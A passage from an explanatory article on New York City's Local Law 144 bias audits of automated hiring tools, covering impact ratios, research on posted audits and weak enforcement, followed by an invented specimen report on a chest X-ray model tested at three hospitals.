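| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

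US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The sample looks almost perfectly even when split by sex alone. One intersectional group falls below 0.8, but it has only 17 members, and selecting one more of them would raise its ratio to 0.90.

An auditor may omit the ratio for a group with less than 2% of the data, but must still give the number of applicants, the selection rate and the reason for the omission. This is a reasonable way to treat small groups, because readers can still see the raw figures.

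Publishing the counts also lets readers catch mistakes, including one in the city's own sample. One table gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the intersectional table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, and a group's overall rate can't be higher than the rates of both its subgroups.

The law has two important gaps. First, it compares how often the tool selects people across groups but not how often it is wrong, so a tool that chose applicants at random would tend to have impact ratios near 1. Second, it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool.

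Second, an auditor may combine data from several employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool for different jobs. One selects 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and the other selects 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.33 for the less favoured sex. Together they select 40 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1. The law splits the results by group but lets auditors pool them across employers, which are the domains here.

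### What employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't tell it apart from an employer that ignored the law.

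For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central list. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team saved a copy.

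The results support the requirement for intersectional groups. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together.

Missing data made many of the other ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose race or sex the employer didn't know. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* people of unknown group, the true selection rate lies between two extremes:

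*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes it selected them all. The city's sample had 250 unknown applicants. The tool selected 75 of the 164 applicants known to be Black women, so the limits for that group are 75 ÷ 414 = 18% and 325 ÷ 414 = 79%. Relative to the published rate for white men, Black women's impact ratio could be between 0.35 and 1.50.

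By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. When reports used real records, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

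Enforcement was weak. Writing in 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action by the city under the law. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a published review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one.

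The fines are also modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use counts as a separate violation. Employers may reasonably expect less trouble from posting nothing than from posting a low ratio, so the law as enforced gave them a reason not to publish.

That may be changing. DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has promised improvements. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

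Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file audits with the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would also keep old audits online, use a format that software can read, and give each tool's version number and the dates of the data. These requirements would work equally well for hospitals and X-ray models.

### A specimen report

The model, the hospitals and all the figures in this example are invented.

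Version 2.1 of the model detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The test data include one X-ray per patient from January to June 2026, with diagnoses by two radiologists. The threshold is 0.4 at every hospital. Under the standard set before testing, the model may miss at most 15% of collapsed lungs at any hospital.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site in the training data? | Yes, with different patients | No | No |
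| Patients tested | 2,000 | 1,500 | 800 |
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 200 | 150 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 20 (10.0%) | 27 (18.0%) | 20 (25.0%) |
| 95% interval | 6.6–14.9% | 12.7–24.9% | 16.8–35.5% |
| False alarms among other patients | 5.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 95% interval | 4.1–6.1% | 4.9–7.4% | 8.0–12.4% |
| Missed cases, women | 9 of 90 | 13 of 70 | 14 of 40 |
| Missed cases, men | 11 of 110 | 14 of 80 | 6 of 40 |
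| Case mix: bedside X-rays among patients with a collapsed lung | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Missed cases expected from case mix | 10.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Meets the standard? | Yes | More data needed | No |

The model was not tested on children, in hospitals in other countries, or with scanners from manufacturers other than the two that supply these hospitals. Hospitals B and C did not record race or ethnicity. At Hospital C, only four patients over 80 had a collapsed lung, which is too few to judge the model's performance for that group. The model missed two of the four.

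Pooling the three hospitals would give 67 missed cases out of 430, or 15.6%, which is well above Hospital A's rate and well below Hospital C's.

The expected rates come from Hospital A, where the model missed 30% of collapsed lungs on bedside X-rays and 5% on the rest. Half of Hospital B's cases were on bedside X-rays, so with the same performance the model would miss 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% of cases at B, close to the 18.0% observed. The model seems to work about as well at B as at A on comparable X-rays. B's doctors still have to plan for nearly one missed case in five, and only a larger test can show whether the model meets the standard there.

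Hospital C has the same share of bedside X-rays as A, but the model missed 2.5 times the share of cases there. Bedside X-rays can't explain that difference, so the developer should look for another cause, such as the scanners or the way the hospital processes its images. The model also missed 35% of women's cases and 15% of men's at C, though its miss rates for women and men were almost equal at A and B. With 40 cases for each sex, the intervals overlap (22–51% and 7–29%), so the developer should retest that gap on new patients before trying to correct it.

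A fourth hospital could compare its scanners and share of bedside X-rays with these columns to see which hospital it most resembles. It should still run its own test before using the model, because Hospital C's share of bedside X-rays made it look just like Hospital A.
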